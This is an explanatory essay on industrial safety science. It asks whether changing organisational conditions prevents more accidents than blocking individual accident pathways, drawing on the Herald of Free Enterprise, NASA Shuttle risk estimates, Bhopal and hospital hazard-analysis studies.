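# Systemic versus event-specific risk reduction: when changing an organisation prevents more accidents than blocking individual pathways

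## Two ways to prevent accidents

Organisations that run ships, aircraft, chemical plants or hospitals can prevent accidents in two ways. They can identify a sequence of events that ends in an accident and block it, for instance by redesigning a valve or adding a check. Or they can change the conditions under which everyone works, such as budgets, staffing, timetables and the behaviour that managers reward, because those conditions raise the odds of many different accidents at once. Most organisations do some of both. It is still unclear which removes more risk for the same effort, but many safety scientists favour changing the organisation, at least where there are too many possible sequences for anyone to foresee.

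### The loss of the Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British car ferry, left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized outside the harbour. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the death toll as 193, five more than the official 1987 report had confirmed. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal investigation, delivered that report on 24 July, according to Hansard (1987), the British parliamentary record.

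In *Engineering a Safer World*, the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) sorts the causes into events, conditions and systemic factors. The events were few. The assistant boatswain, who was responsible for closing the doors, was asleep in his cabin when the call to stations sounded. The first officer, who had to stay on the car deck until the doors were shut, went back to the wheelhouse too early. His presence was a barrier, which is a device, procedure or check that should stop an accident before harm occurs. He was supposed to check the assistant boatswain's work, but the ship still sailed with her doors open.

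Leveson's conditions are the circumstances that let those events happen. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit the ship, and the spring tides were high, so the crew had to lower the bow with ballast water to let vehicles reach the upper deck. The first officer left before the doors had closed because he wanted to keep to the schedule.

The systemic factors affected the events only indirectly. Townsend Thoresen, the owner, was competing with other ferry companies, so it needed ships that loaded, unloaded and accelerated quickly. Its managers pressed the captain and first officer to keep strictly to schedule. Leveson argues that an investigator who looks no further than the sailor who was asleep will miss how this competition contributed to the accident.

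Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) traces the same accident to decisions in six areas: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and passenger managers allowed too many people aboard. All of this made the ship less stable. The company had also transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the docking procedure changed because the berth differed from the one at Calais. Each decision-maker was trying to keep costs down in his own part of the business. None of them could see everything that affected the safety of his own decision, because it also depended on what people in other departments and firms were deciding.

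An accident pathway is a particular sequence or combination of events and conditions that ends in an accident, such as the Herald's open doors, low bow and departure. A latent condition is a weakness already present in a system before the events that trigger an accident, such as the Herald's poor stability. Drift is the gradual movement of everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation under pressure of cost and workload. Rasmussen saw this slow migration towards an accident at Zeebrugge, as well as in the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl.

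### What would have stopped it

A lamp on the bridge that lit up whenever the bow doors were open would very probably have saved the ship. Such a lamp is an event-specific measure, which blocks one or a few identified pathways. It is cheap, anyone can test it at the quay, and its effect is easy to state. However, it would not have helped with an overloaded ship or a hole in the hull, and it can also fail. Leveson describes an Air Force system with a main relief valve and a spare to use if the main one stuck. A lamp was supposed to show that the main valve had opened, but the engineers had wired it to show only that power had reached the valve. The valve stayed shut, the operator trusted the lamp and did not open the spare, and the system exploded. A door lamp that took its signal from the control switch instead of the door would have the same defect.

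Watertight partitions across the car deck would have confined the water whether it came in through the bow doors, a stern door or a gash from a collision. The car deck of such a ferry is one long open space, and loose water runs to whichever side the ship is leaning, which makes her lean further. Partitions are a class-wide control, meaning an engineering measure that prevents or limits a whole class of accidents whatever the pathway. Lifeboats and the containment building around a nuclear reactor are other examples. Someone still has to foresee the class of accident, though not the sequence of events that leads to it, and partitions against flooding are no help in a fire. They also slow down loading, which gives an owner whose business depends on quick turnarounds a reason to do without them.

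The remaining option was to change the company. A systemic factor is a condition of the organisation or its surroundings, such as budget pressure, that affects the likelihood of many pathways. A systemic measure targets such a factor instead of any single pathway. For Townsend Thoresen, this might have meant adding slack to the timetable and having managers back any officer who held a ship at the quay. The first officer would then have had less reason to leave the car deck.

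Judging from the events alone, I would guess that change was less sure to save the Herald than the lamp. The assistant boatswain would still have been asleep, and an officer with time to spare can still assume that a colleague has done his job.

On the other hand, the same slack in the timetable would have helped prevent other hurried mistakes on every other sailing, including those that nobody had thought to fit a lamp for. It would not have addressed every cause in Rasmussen's diagram, since extra weight from a shipyard does not depend on the timetable. The people in the diagram were all under pressure to keep costs down, and one company can hardly relax that pressure while its competitors do not.

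The official response went beyond the doors. The inquiry also led to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, a permanent body for investigating accidents at sea, which changed the environment in which every British shipping company operated.

### Where the categories blur

These labels classify measures by their target, but a measure can also have effects beyond it. For example, a departure checklist with a line for the bow doors is a barrier against one omission. But if the crew reads it aloud together, and the most junior sailor may stop the departure when a line has no answer, people who never used to question an officer may start to do so, even about matters that are not on the list. If accidents then fall, a drop in those unrelated to any line on the checklist would suggest that this wider effect contributed. The total alone cannot show which effect was responsible.

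Class-wide controls can also depend on the organisation. The Titanic had too few lifeboats, and its crew held no lifeboat drills. Leveson thinks overconfidence in a supposedly unsinkable ship most likely contributed to both, and to the excessive speed and the poor watch for icebergs.

Even sorting causes involves choice. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", the name of the radio beacon he wanted. Leveson gives seven plausible explanations for that entry, including that the pilot was in a rush, that the printed chart labelled the beacon "R" although the computer did not, that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate names, and that no worldwide standard governed the navigation databases. Two investigators could both read these facts correctly and still recommend different changes.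 One who settles on the rushed pilot will recommend a cross-check between pilots, while one who settles on the missing standard will recommend a much larger change.

Much of the debate about systemic measures concerns safety culture, which is an organisation's shared attitudes and practices around safety. Researchers usually measure it through safety climate, which is what employees say in surveys about the priority their organisation gives to safety. Safety climate can differ from safety culture. For example, a ship's crew may say in a survey that safety comes first and still leave port without checking the doors.

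### Where the argument comes from

Safety specialists were looking beyond hardware before the Herald accident. Jerome Lederer, who directed safety for NASA's crewed Apollo flights, wrote in 1968 that system safety "goes beyond the hardware". His list of what it covers, which Leveson reprints, includes the motivation of designers, the attitudes of top management, politics, resources and public sentiment. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in some complex technologies. During the 1990s, the psychologist James Reason developed the idea of latent conditions, and Rasmussen developed the idea of drift. Since 2004, Leveson has worked on an accident model that treats safety as a matter of control, from the machine up to the regulator. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika applied this tradition to artificial intelligence in *X-Risk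 Analysis for AI Research*. These writers do not agree on everything. Leveson criticises Reason for treating the simultaneous failure of several defences as a rare coincidence, because she thinks management decisions usually lie behind all of the failures.

### Four premises

Put as an argument, the case for changing the organisation needs four premises, each of them true at least to some degree:

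1. Most of the risk lies in pathways that nobody has listed.
2. Many pathways share causes.
3. Organisations can change those causes deliberately.
4. The change lasts, and it does not create new risks of comparable size.

Sometimes the pathway that matters is obvious. By Leveson's figures, 16,000 American railway workers died while coupling wagons between 1888 and 1894, and another 170,000 were crippled. Managers blamed carelessness. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers, and three years later *Scientific American* reported that the death rate had dropped by 35 per cent. It took a law to make the companies pay for the couplers, but managers' attitudes did not have to change first.

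The Air Force relief valves, by contrast, are evidence against relying on lists of pathways. Analysts had put the design through an extensive probabilistic risk assessment, which lists pathways, estimates the probability of each and adds up the probabilities. They correctly concluded that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but their list did not include the wiring of the lamp. The case does not by itself favour reforming the organisation, because a class-wide control also works against pathways that nobody has listed. A stronger casing around the valves, for example, might have contained the explosion whatever caused it.

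A systemic measure can prevent many different accidents when they share a cause. Leveson gives the example of an offshore oil platform, whose foundation, supporting frame and deck can each fail in a storm. Suppose, for illustration, that each fails in one storm out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three occur together in one storm out of a million. If a tight budget led to the same inferior material being used in all three parts, they may fail in the same storms, and all three could fail together in as many as one storm out of a hundred. Engineers call the failure of several barriers or parts for one shared reason a common-cause failure. A shared cause does not always require a change in the organisation. If the cause is bad steel, having an inspector test the steel may be enough, without changing the budget.

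Investigators may trace a wreck to a deeper cause, such as competition, without finding a way to change it. They also cannot tell from the wreck how much the competition mattered, because ferries whose owners faced the same pressure also crossed the Channel safely. To learn whether easing the pressure lowers the accident rate, researchers have to compare organisations that eased it with organisations that did not, or track the same organisations before and after the change.

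Rasmussen depicts safety culture campaigns as pushing against two pressures, management's wish for efficiency and workers' wish to save effort, which both remain when a campaign ends. He also reports that attempts to make a system safer by fixing local features often had little effect because people adapted to the changes in ways nobody had predicted. He meant this as a criticism of piecemeal fixes, but people also adapt to organisational reforms. A ferry company that gives its crews more time in port may try to recover the lost revenue by carrying more on each sailing, and excess load was already one of the branches in his diagram of the Zeebrugge accident.

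## Why accident pathways cannot all be listed

The case for changing the organisation rests on the assumption that most of the risk lies in pathways nobody has listed. Few people dispute that lists of pathways are incomplete. Showing that the missing pathways carry more risk than the listed ones is harder, and the evidence comes mostly from rockets, reactors and hospital pharmacies.

### How analysts add up risk

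*Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a slide presentation, reduces probabilistic risk assessment to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. To answer them, analysts often draw a fault tree, starting with the accident at the top and working downwards, asking at each step what would have to happen to produce the event above. If several independent events must all happen, they multiply the probabilities. If any one event would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

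The Air Force relief valves, whose misleading lamp led to an explosion, make a convenient example. The numbers here are invented.

- The vessel bursts if all of these happen:
  - the pressure rises too high (once a year)
  - the main valve sticks shut (1 time in 100)
  - the spare valve stays shut (about 2 times in 100), because either
    - the spare sticks (1 time in 100), or
    - the operator fails to open it (1 time in 100)

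Multiplying 1 by 1/100 by 2/100 gives 2 in 10,000 a year, or one explosion in 5,000 years. But an operator who trusts the lamp will usually leave the spare alone. If that happens nine times in ten, the vessel bursts about once in 110 years, 45 times as often. The only figure that changed is the operator's, from 2/100 to 9/10, and an analyst who did not know where the lamp's wire ran had no reason to change it.

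A pathway that nobody thought of adds nothing to the estimated total risk, so omissions always lower the estimate. The estimate can still be too high if analysts are too pessimistic about the pathways they did list. For example, Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, reports that a NASA assessment gave the Apollo programme a less than 5 per cent chance of success. Apollo later reached the Moon without losing anyone in space.

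The total also depends on how people will run the plant. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen points out that a risk figure holds only while staff meet the assumptions behind it, including those about maintenance. Owners typically use the analysis to get a design accepted and then put it away. If maintenance later slips, the figure no longer describes the plant. Rasmussen thought finding hazards depended largely on the analyst's experience and creativity, especially where human activity was involved. He was more confident about purely technical faults. He believed a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works systematically through the drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments, could cover every causal path on the drawing.

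### Combinations

Suppose a plant has 100 possible abnormal conditions, such as a worn seal, a missing label or a new operator on the night shift. An analyst can consider each of them alone in a day or two. But there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 combinations of three. An analyst who spent one minute on each combination of three would need about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. There are nearly four million combinations of four.

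Counting the combinations exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because most are harmless and a computer can work through those in a model of the plant. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, consider probabilistic risk assessment generally effective when failures spread along connections that the designers intended, but typically ineffective for interactions that have little to do with those connections. The insulating foam on the Space Shuttle's fuel tank, for instance, had no designed connection to the wing. In 2003 a piece of it came off during the launch of Columbia and punctured the wing's leading edge, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. A faster computer would not have found that pathway unless someone had first added the possibility of foam hitting the wing to the model.

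### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents centred on unexpected combinations of failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He thought two properties made a system prone to accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can interact in ways operators do not expect and cannot immediately see or understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest. A university is complex, but a problem in one department may take weeks to reach another, so people have time to fix it. In a system with both properties, failures can combine in a way nobody predicted and spread before operators work out what is happening.

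Perrow called the results system accidents and argued that they were inevitable, or "normal". He concluded that people should not build a system if the consequences of such an accident would be extremely serious. He did not expect safety devices to prevent these accidents, because each device adds parts and therefore possible interactions. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

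Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of what Perrow wrote about redundancy (adding spare parts and backup devices), but object that he considered no other engineering remedy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or shape plugs so that each fits only the right socket. These changes can remove pathways without adding complexity, and designers don't have to list every pathway removed. Their example of deliberately loose coupling is air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors with limited contact between them. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

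Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow's chart of industries also fits the accident record badly. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining is relatively low on the chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some industries' coupling from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If he did, the chart cannot be evidence that coupling causes accidents.

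These criticisms weaken the claim that an industry is doomed to have accidents because of what it makes much more than they weaken the claim that analysts cannot foresee every interaction, which Leveson and colleagues accept. The claim that accidents are inevitable is also hard to test without a rate, because anything with a fixed chance of happening each year will almost certainly happen eventually. The simpler designs that Leveson recommends are often less efficient, so managers have to agree to give up some output to use them.

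### What NASA's estimates left out

Accidents sometimes reveal how much an earlier analysis would have missed. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the Space Shuttle's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at earlier dates. The estimate for the first flight, in 1981, is a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew.

Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated the risk as if NASA had never lost Challenger or Columbia. Those accidents had exposed the dangers of booster failure and of debris hitting the Shuttle during ascent. For these two causes, the recalculation used the probabilities that analysts assigned after both accidents and the changes that followed. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the full risk was about five times the recalculated risk. By this calculation, a careful assessment at that date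 would have missed about four-fifths of the risk.

The calculation is uncertain because nobody knows what estimate a careful analyst in 1986 would have given for booster failure. The retrospective figures may also be too high. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper account of NASA's study that put the odds of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. NASA completed the first 24 flights without a loss, but if those odds were right, it had only about a 7 per cent chance of doing so.

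Risk estimates made during the Shuttle programme varied widely. NASA's director of Shuttle operations put the agency's pre-Challenger estimate at 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, while Jones gives management's figure as 1 in 100,000.

| Estimate | Odds of losing a Shuttle on one flight | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Benjamin and colleagues |
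| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983, using more failure data | About 1 in 35 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| NASA's working engineers, at the time of Challenger | About 1 in 100 | Jones |
| Science Applications International Corp., just after Challenger | 1 in 78 | Los Angeles Times |
| NASA, 1995, covering part of the vehicle | 1 in 131 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| NASA, 2003 to 2010, full assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Benjamin and colleagues |
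| What happened, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 | Jones |

NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger, so the later estimates are for a different vehicle and do not contradict the 1 in 12 figure for the first flight. Weatherwax's estimate was much closer to that figure than Wiggins's had been a year earlier.

Risk could also rise without anyone intending it. After NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, more debris began to hit the Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this increased the chance of losing a crew by about 80 per cent. Even a complete list of accident pathways would have needed revising after that change.

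Rockets in general fail often enough for their failure rate to be measured. Among 15 launch systems that had flown at least five times by 1999, 28 per cent of the first five launches failed. The long-run failure rate across 19 systems was about 7 per cent. Engineers removed the cause of each failure once they had seen it, and the chance of losing a rocket typically halved after about 40 flights. Some of the improvement came from better technology, so the fourfold difference is only a rough guide to how much the designers had overlooked.

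The evidence from nuclear power is thinner. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 for each year an American reactor ran. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, with core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more core melts in that time would have been about 4 per cent. But the study was about American reactors, and Chernobyl was Soviet. Of the three accidents, Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover.

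For a complex system with little or no operating experience, Benjamin and colleagues consider unknown and underappreciated risks to be typically four times as large as the known ones. They suggest a ratio of about one for a new system built from familiar technology, under little time pressure and with safety ahead of cost, and up to nine where time pressure is extreme and safety ranks well below the schedule. If this pattern is real, it strongly supports changing organisations, because it means that how managers run a project affects how much risk analysts miss. However, the lowest ratio comes from one American rocket, the Delta, and the highest from one Soviet family, Molniya and Soyuz. Delta also inherited its technology from an earlier rocket whose faults engineers had already found, so management may not explain the difference.

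### Two groups, one clinic

If hazard analysis were close to complete, two competent groups examining the same system should produce similar lists. Potts, Anderson and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), at a London service where pharmacists look after patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same chart of the service's tasks.

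One group spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators go through the tasks asking what would happen if something went wrong. The other spent six hours on Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which the group lists the ways each step could fail and scores them for likelihood and severity. The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the other group found 72. Only 17 of the 61 fully matched a risk on the longer list, and another 11 matched in part. The six-hour group identified 12 risks as very serious and worth analysing further, none of which had a full match on the SWIFT list.

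Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. The SWIFT group had found about 32 per cent of the other group's risks, counting partial matches as half. If it had found the same share of all the risks in the service, its 61 would imply a total of about 190. The two lists together contain roughly 110 different risks, so both groups would have missed about 80.

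This estimate only works if the groups are independent and every risk is equally easy to find. Both groups will list the obvious risks, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too low. They may also describe the same risk so differently that nobody spots the match, which makes the total too high. The estimate also leaves out anything beyond the task chart, which covered only work under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had found serious problems in communication with other services, particularly family doctors, but these were largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the handling of needles.

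Risks missing from a list might not matter much if they are minor. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of work on surgery, describes a SWIFT study that identified 102 risks. The top 20 recommendations covered about 75 per cent of the estimated risk. This supports concentrating on a few fixes, but the estimate includes only the risks that the participants knew about.

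In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two hospital teams that had listed ways in which treatment with the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin could go wrong. The researchers then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. They found 22 relevant incidents, 13 of which were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of failure in the reports. Omitted doses are easy to foresee, but neither team had listed them. The sample is small, and the incidents that the researchers could match to the lists had caused minor harm or none, so the result may not apply to disasters.

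Using several methods of hazard analysis should help, but it takes time. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 49 of which used a single method. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes hospital care for children and adolescents, where staff proposed 19 topics for analysis over six months and completed eight. Seven of the other 11 were not completed because the participants did not have time. How much an organisation knows about its hazards therefore depends partly on its staffing.

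### The chance of a new kind of incident

An organisation that keeps records of its incidents can estimate how likely the next one is to be of a type it has never seen. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Count the incidents that are the only ones of their type, and divide by the number of all incidents:

chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all recorded incidents

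If a hospital has recorded 40 incidents, and 12 of them are of types that occurred only once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 12/40, or 30 per cent. This estimate comes from comparing each report with the other 39. Twelve of the reports describe a type of incident that appears in none of the others, so each of those 12 would have been new to someone who had read only the rest of the file.

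The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same. If the hospital introduces new software or halves the night shift, the old records are a poor guide, and the true chance of something new is probably higher than the estimate. Drift causes the same problem more slowly. The estimate also depends on how finely staff sort the reports. Few types will occur only once if staff put every mistake with a drug under "medication error", but nearly all will if they separate the mistakes by drug, ward and time of day.

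New types of incident may be trivial, so even if they make up 30 per cent of incidents, they may not cause 30 per cent of the harm. The method also needs many records. The three core melts all happened differently, so the formula gives a 100 per cent chance that the next will be different again, but three accidents are far too few to justify that confidence. The method is more useful for minor incidents and near misses, where an organisation may have hundreds of reports.

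### Hazards that someone had already reported

In many disasters, though, somebody had already reported the pathway. Benjamin and colleagues themselves describe both Shuttle accidents as "underappreciated rather than unknown". Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the booster seals could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident that foam could damage the Shuttle. At the Bhopal chemical plant, an audit had warned managers of hazards well before the 1984 gas leak.

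This is a serious problem for the premise. The fivefold gap in the Shuttle's risk arose largely because people badly misjudged hazards they knew about, and listing more pathways would not have closed it. If most disasters are like this, safety scientists have put too much weight on unforeseeable pathways.

However, the warnings were less clear than they may seem, because the seals and the foam were only two of thousands of known problems. Dulac and colleagues report that the Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing it to fly with a potential problem that engineers had not fully resolved. It also had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, including some with a backup.

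A study for NASA found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40, according to Jones, but the agency chose to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Shuttle was politically vulnerable, and NASA had won support for it by promising frequent, cheap flights. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

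Changing an organisation can also reduce risk when every pathway has been listed. Managers decide how much time analysts get, which figures to believe and which hazards to spend money on. If they become more willing to act on warnings, they can reduce the risk from any reported hazard. But engineers can also block a known pathway directly. A sound seal would have prevented the Challenger accident even if nothing else at NASA had changed.

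Jones thinks the usual emphasis on NASA's culture misses the main problem, a dangerous Shuttle design with no escape system for the crew. He blames the decision during Apollo to stop analysing risk, and thinks NASA should have done more analysis while designing the Shuttle. This is an argument for better lists of accident pathways, but it is also about management because, according to Jones, the NASA administrator stopped the analysis for fear that the numbers would do "irreparable harm".

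## How one condition opens many pathways

The second premise in the case for changing organisations is that many accident pathways share organisational causes. Even a complete list of pathways would not show which ones do. If Jones is right about NASA, a single decision to stop analysing risk left engineers knowing less about every hazard on the Shuttle, including the booster seals. Rasmussen and Reason both tried to explain how pathways come to share such causes.

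### Rasmussen's three limits

Rasmussen began by observing that written instructions never specify every detail of a job. People still choose their methods and timing, and they follow rules to the letter so rarely that civil servants can strike by doing so.

This freedom has three limits. If the work costs too much, the organisation fails. If it takes too much effort, the staff cannot keep it up. If it becomes too dangerous, people lose control of the process and may have an accident.

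Managers push work away from the cost limit by asking for more output for less money, and workers move away from the workload limit by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to push practice towards the safety limit without anyone having to decide to take a bigger risk, because people constantly try small variations and tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random motion of gas molecules.

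The cost and workload limits are also easier to notice. A manager who overspends can see it in the accounts, and an overworked nurse feels it the same day. Reason (1990) pointed out in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that money spent on production brings fairly certain results and quick feedback, while money spent on safety does not. Accidents depend partly on luck, so a manager who cuts the safety budget may go years without one.

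### Why barriers decay together

Hazardous plants usually have several barriers, so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. Because no accident follows, people may not notice the failure.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks every prescription for a dangerous drug, and two nurses then check each dose. On a short-staffed ward, the second nurse starts signing without looking. No patient is harmed, because the pharmacist and the first nurse catch the errors. The pharmacy is short of staff too, so the pharmacist starts reading prescriptions faster, trusting the two nurses to catch anything he misses. Again no patient is harmed, at least for a while. Each shortcut would be fairly safe if everyone else were still checking properly. Together they leave the first nurse as the only person who is, and she does not know it.

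Rasmussen argued that how far one person can safely go depends on what other people have already done, often in departments that person never sees. He concluded that safety barriers are likely to decay together where pressure to cut costs dominates. Staff may also come to see each shortcut as normal, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. Several barriers can then fail for the same reason, known as a common-cause failure, and a risk assessment that treats the barriers as independent will underestimate how likely this is.

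Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, describe how success can start a decline in safety. Strict oversight brings the accident rate down. After some quiet years the oversight looks like a waste of money, so managers cut inspections and training. Accidents do not increase at once, so the cuts appear harmless. When accidents do increase, the link to the cuts is hard to see.

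Fear of punishment hides the decline further. When the American aviation regulator promised not to prosecute pilots who reported near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. After it withdrew the promise, reports fell to about a sixth. The number of near-collisions probably did not change that much.

Rasmussen's model does not quantify how fast organisations drift or how much opposing pressure would stop them. He supported it with disasters such as the Herald of Free Enterprise, which cannot show how often organisations under the same pressure stay safe. Broken rules found after an accident are weak evidence too. If people hardly ever follow rules to the letter, an investigator could probably find broken rules at a plant that has never had an accident. A better test would track the condition of barriers over several years at many plants, including those where nothing went wrong.

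### Mosquitoes and swamps

Reason focused on how decisions at the top of an organisation reach the people who do the work. In *Human error*, he distinguishes latent conditions from active failures, which are errors and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system. The operators at Chernobyl committed active failures when they switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures. These decisions can make errors more likely, for example by leaving staff tired or short of time. They can also weaken the barriers that should catch errors, such as when operators cannot trust their alarms.

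Poor training is a latent condition that can open many pathways to accidents. It can leave workers overloaded, rushed or unaware of a hazard, and a rushed worker can make a practically unlimited variety of mistakes. Better training could in principle prevent a large class of these mistakes, including ones nobody has imagined.

Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes. People can swat them one at a time, but more keep coming, so it is better to drain the swamps where they breed, which represent latent conditions. In the same passage he recommends more effective defences, because he accepts that some errors are inevitable. His argument therefore supports class-wide controls as well as changes to the organisation.

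He also thought latent conditions were easier to find in advance than the errors that set off accidents. If so, safety specialists would not need a complete list of pathways. But in 1990 he admitted that his theory was still too vague to use, and that it would fail if people could recognise latent conditions only after an accident. He wrote that it needed a set of general warning signs with a proven link to accidents across many kinds of system. Ten years later, in *Human error*, he wrote that people can find and correct latent conditions before an accident, but he did not supply those signs.

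A nuclear power industry body traced 180 significant events, reported in 1983 and 1984, to 387 root causes. It classed 52 per cent of the causes as human performance problems and 33 per cent as design deficiencies. Reason calculated that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of all the causes, and he attributed most of the rest to maintenance or management.

The 8 per cent seems to include only failures to follow procedures, which made up 16 per cent of the human problems. Poor procedures made up 43 per cent, lack of knowledge or training 18 per cent and miscommunication 6 per cent. Blaming operators for some of the miscommunication would raise the 8 per cent.

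### Bhopal

In December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The chemical reacts violently with water, so the tank heated up and toxic gas escaped over the surrounding neighbourhoods. Leveson cites conservative estimates of 2,000 deaths, 10,000 permanent disabilities and 200,000 injuries.

Demand for the chemical had dropped sharply after 1981, and by Leveson's account the plant was running at less than half capacity. Union Carbide pressed its Indian managers to reduce losses without telling them how. The managers halved the maintenance and operating staff, cut back maintenance procedures and abolished the post of second-shift supervisor. If a worker did not turn up for a shift, nobody filled in. Many skilled employees left for more secure jobs.

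The table below follows Leveson's account and adds details from the National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) and from Union Carbide's own report, as quoted in the campaign article *The Crime of Union Carbide*.

| Barrier | Its state at the time of the leak | Link to cost-cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration, to keep the tank at 5°C or below | Off since June; tank at 15 to 20°C | Direct: managers switched it off to save money |
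| High-temperature alarm | Threshold raised from 11°C to 20°C | Indirect: the tank was warmer without refrigeration |
| Metal disc to back up leaky valves during pipe washing | Missing | Probable: the worker responsible was absent and the supervisor's post was gone |
| Scrubber, to neutralise escaping gas | On standby, and too small | None for its size, a design fault |
| Flare tower, to burn escaping gas | Out of service with a corroded pipe, and too small | None for its size; maintenance cuts may have delayed the repair |
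| Water curtain, to knock down gas | Reached 50 feet at most; the gas came out at 108 feet | None: a design fault |

Cost-cutting therefore explains several of the failures, but not all. The pressure of the escaping gas was nearly two and a half times what the scrubber could handle, and the gas was at least 80°C too hot for it, so the scrubber would have been too small even if the plant had been profitable. Even the clearest link to cost, the missing refrigeration, depends on Leveson's account, since the National Academies say only that the refrigeration had moved to another part of the plant.

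Some of the design faults were also failures of management. Two years earlier, a Union Carbide safety team had reported leaking valves, faulty gauges and pipe cleaning without the metal discs, and had recommended a more powerful water curtain. The plant made none of the recommended changes, and Leveson reports a dispute over whether the Indian subsidiary ever received all the findings. She does not attribute this failure to cost. A larger budget would not have fixed it unless someone was also responsible for acting on audits.

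Investigators still disagree about how the water got in. The *Loss Prevention Bulletin* (2014) discusses three theories: that workers washing pipes let it in, that someone added it deliberately, and that it seeped in over several weeks along with other contaminants. The metal disc was meant to keep out water from pipe washing, so it would not have stopped a saboteur. Refrigeration would probably have helped in all three cases. Union Carbide concluded in its own report that a colder tank would have reacted more slowly and given staff considerably more time to respond.

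Refrigeration is a class-wide control against runaway reactions, so Bhopal is evidence for such controls as much as for changing organisations. The two are hard to separate here because the plant had a refrigeration system and its managers switched it off.

According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, Union Carbide's management received a safety survey of the Bhopal plant's sister plant in West Virginia less than three months before the disaster. The survey described how cooling water could leak from a condenser into the storage tanks and start a runaway reaction. Blocking that leak would not have kept out water from pipe washing.

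### Would something else have caused the accident?

Rasmussen thought that if an extra safety measure had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later. Leveson makes the same claim about Bhopal and the missing disc. The claim could mean two things, with different consequences for anyone deciding whether to block a pathway.

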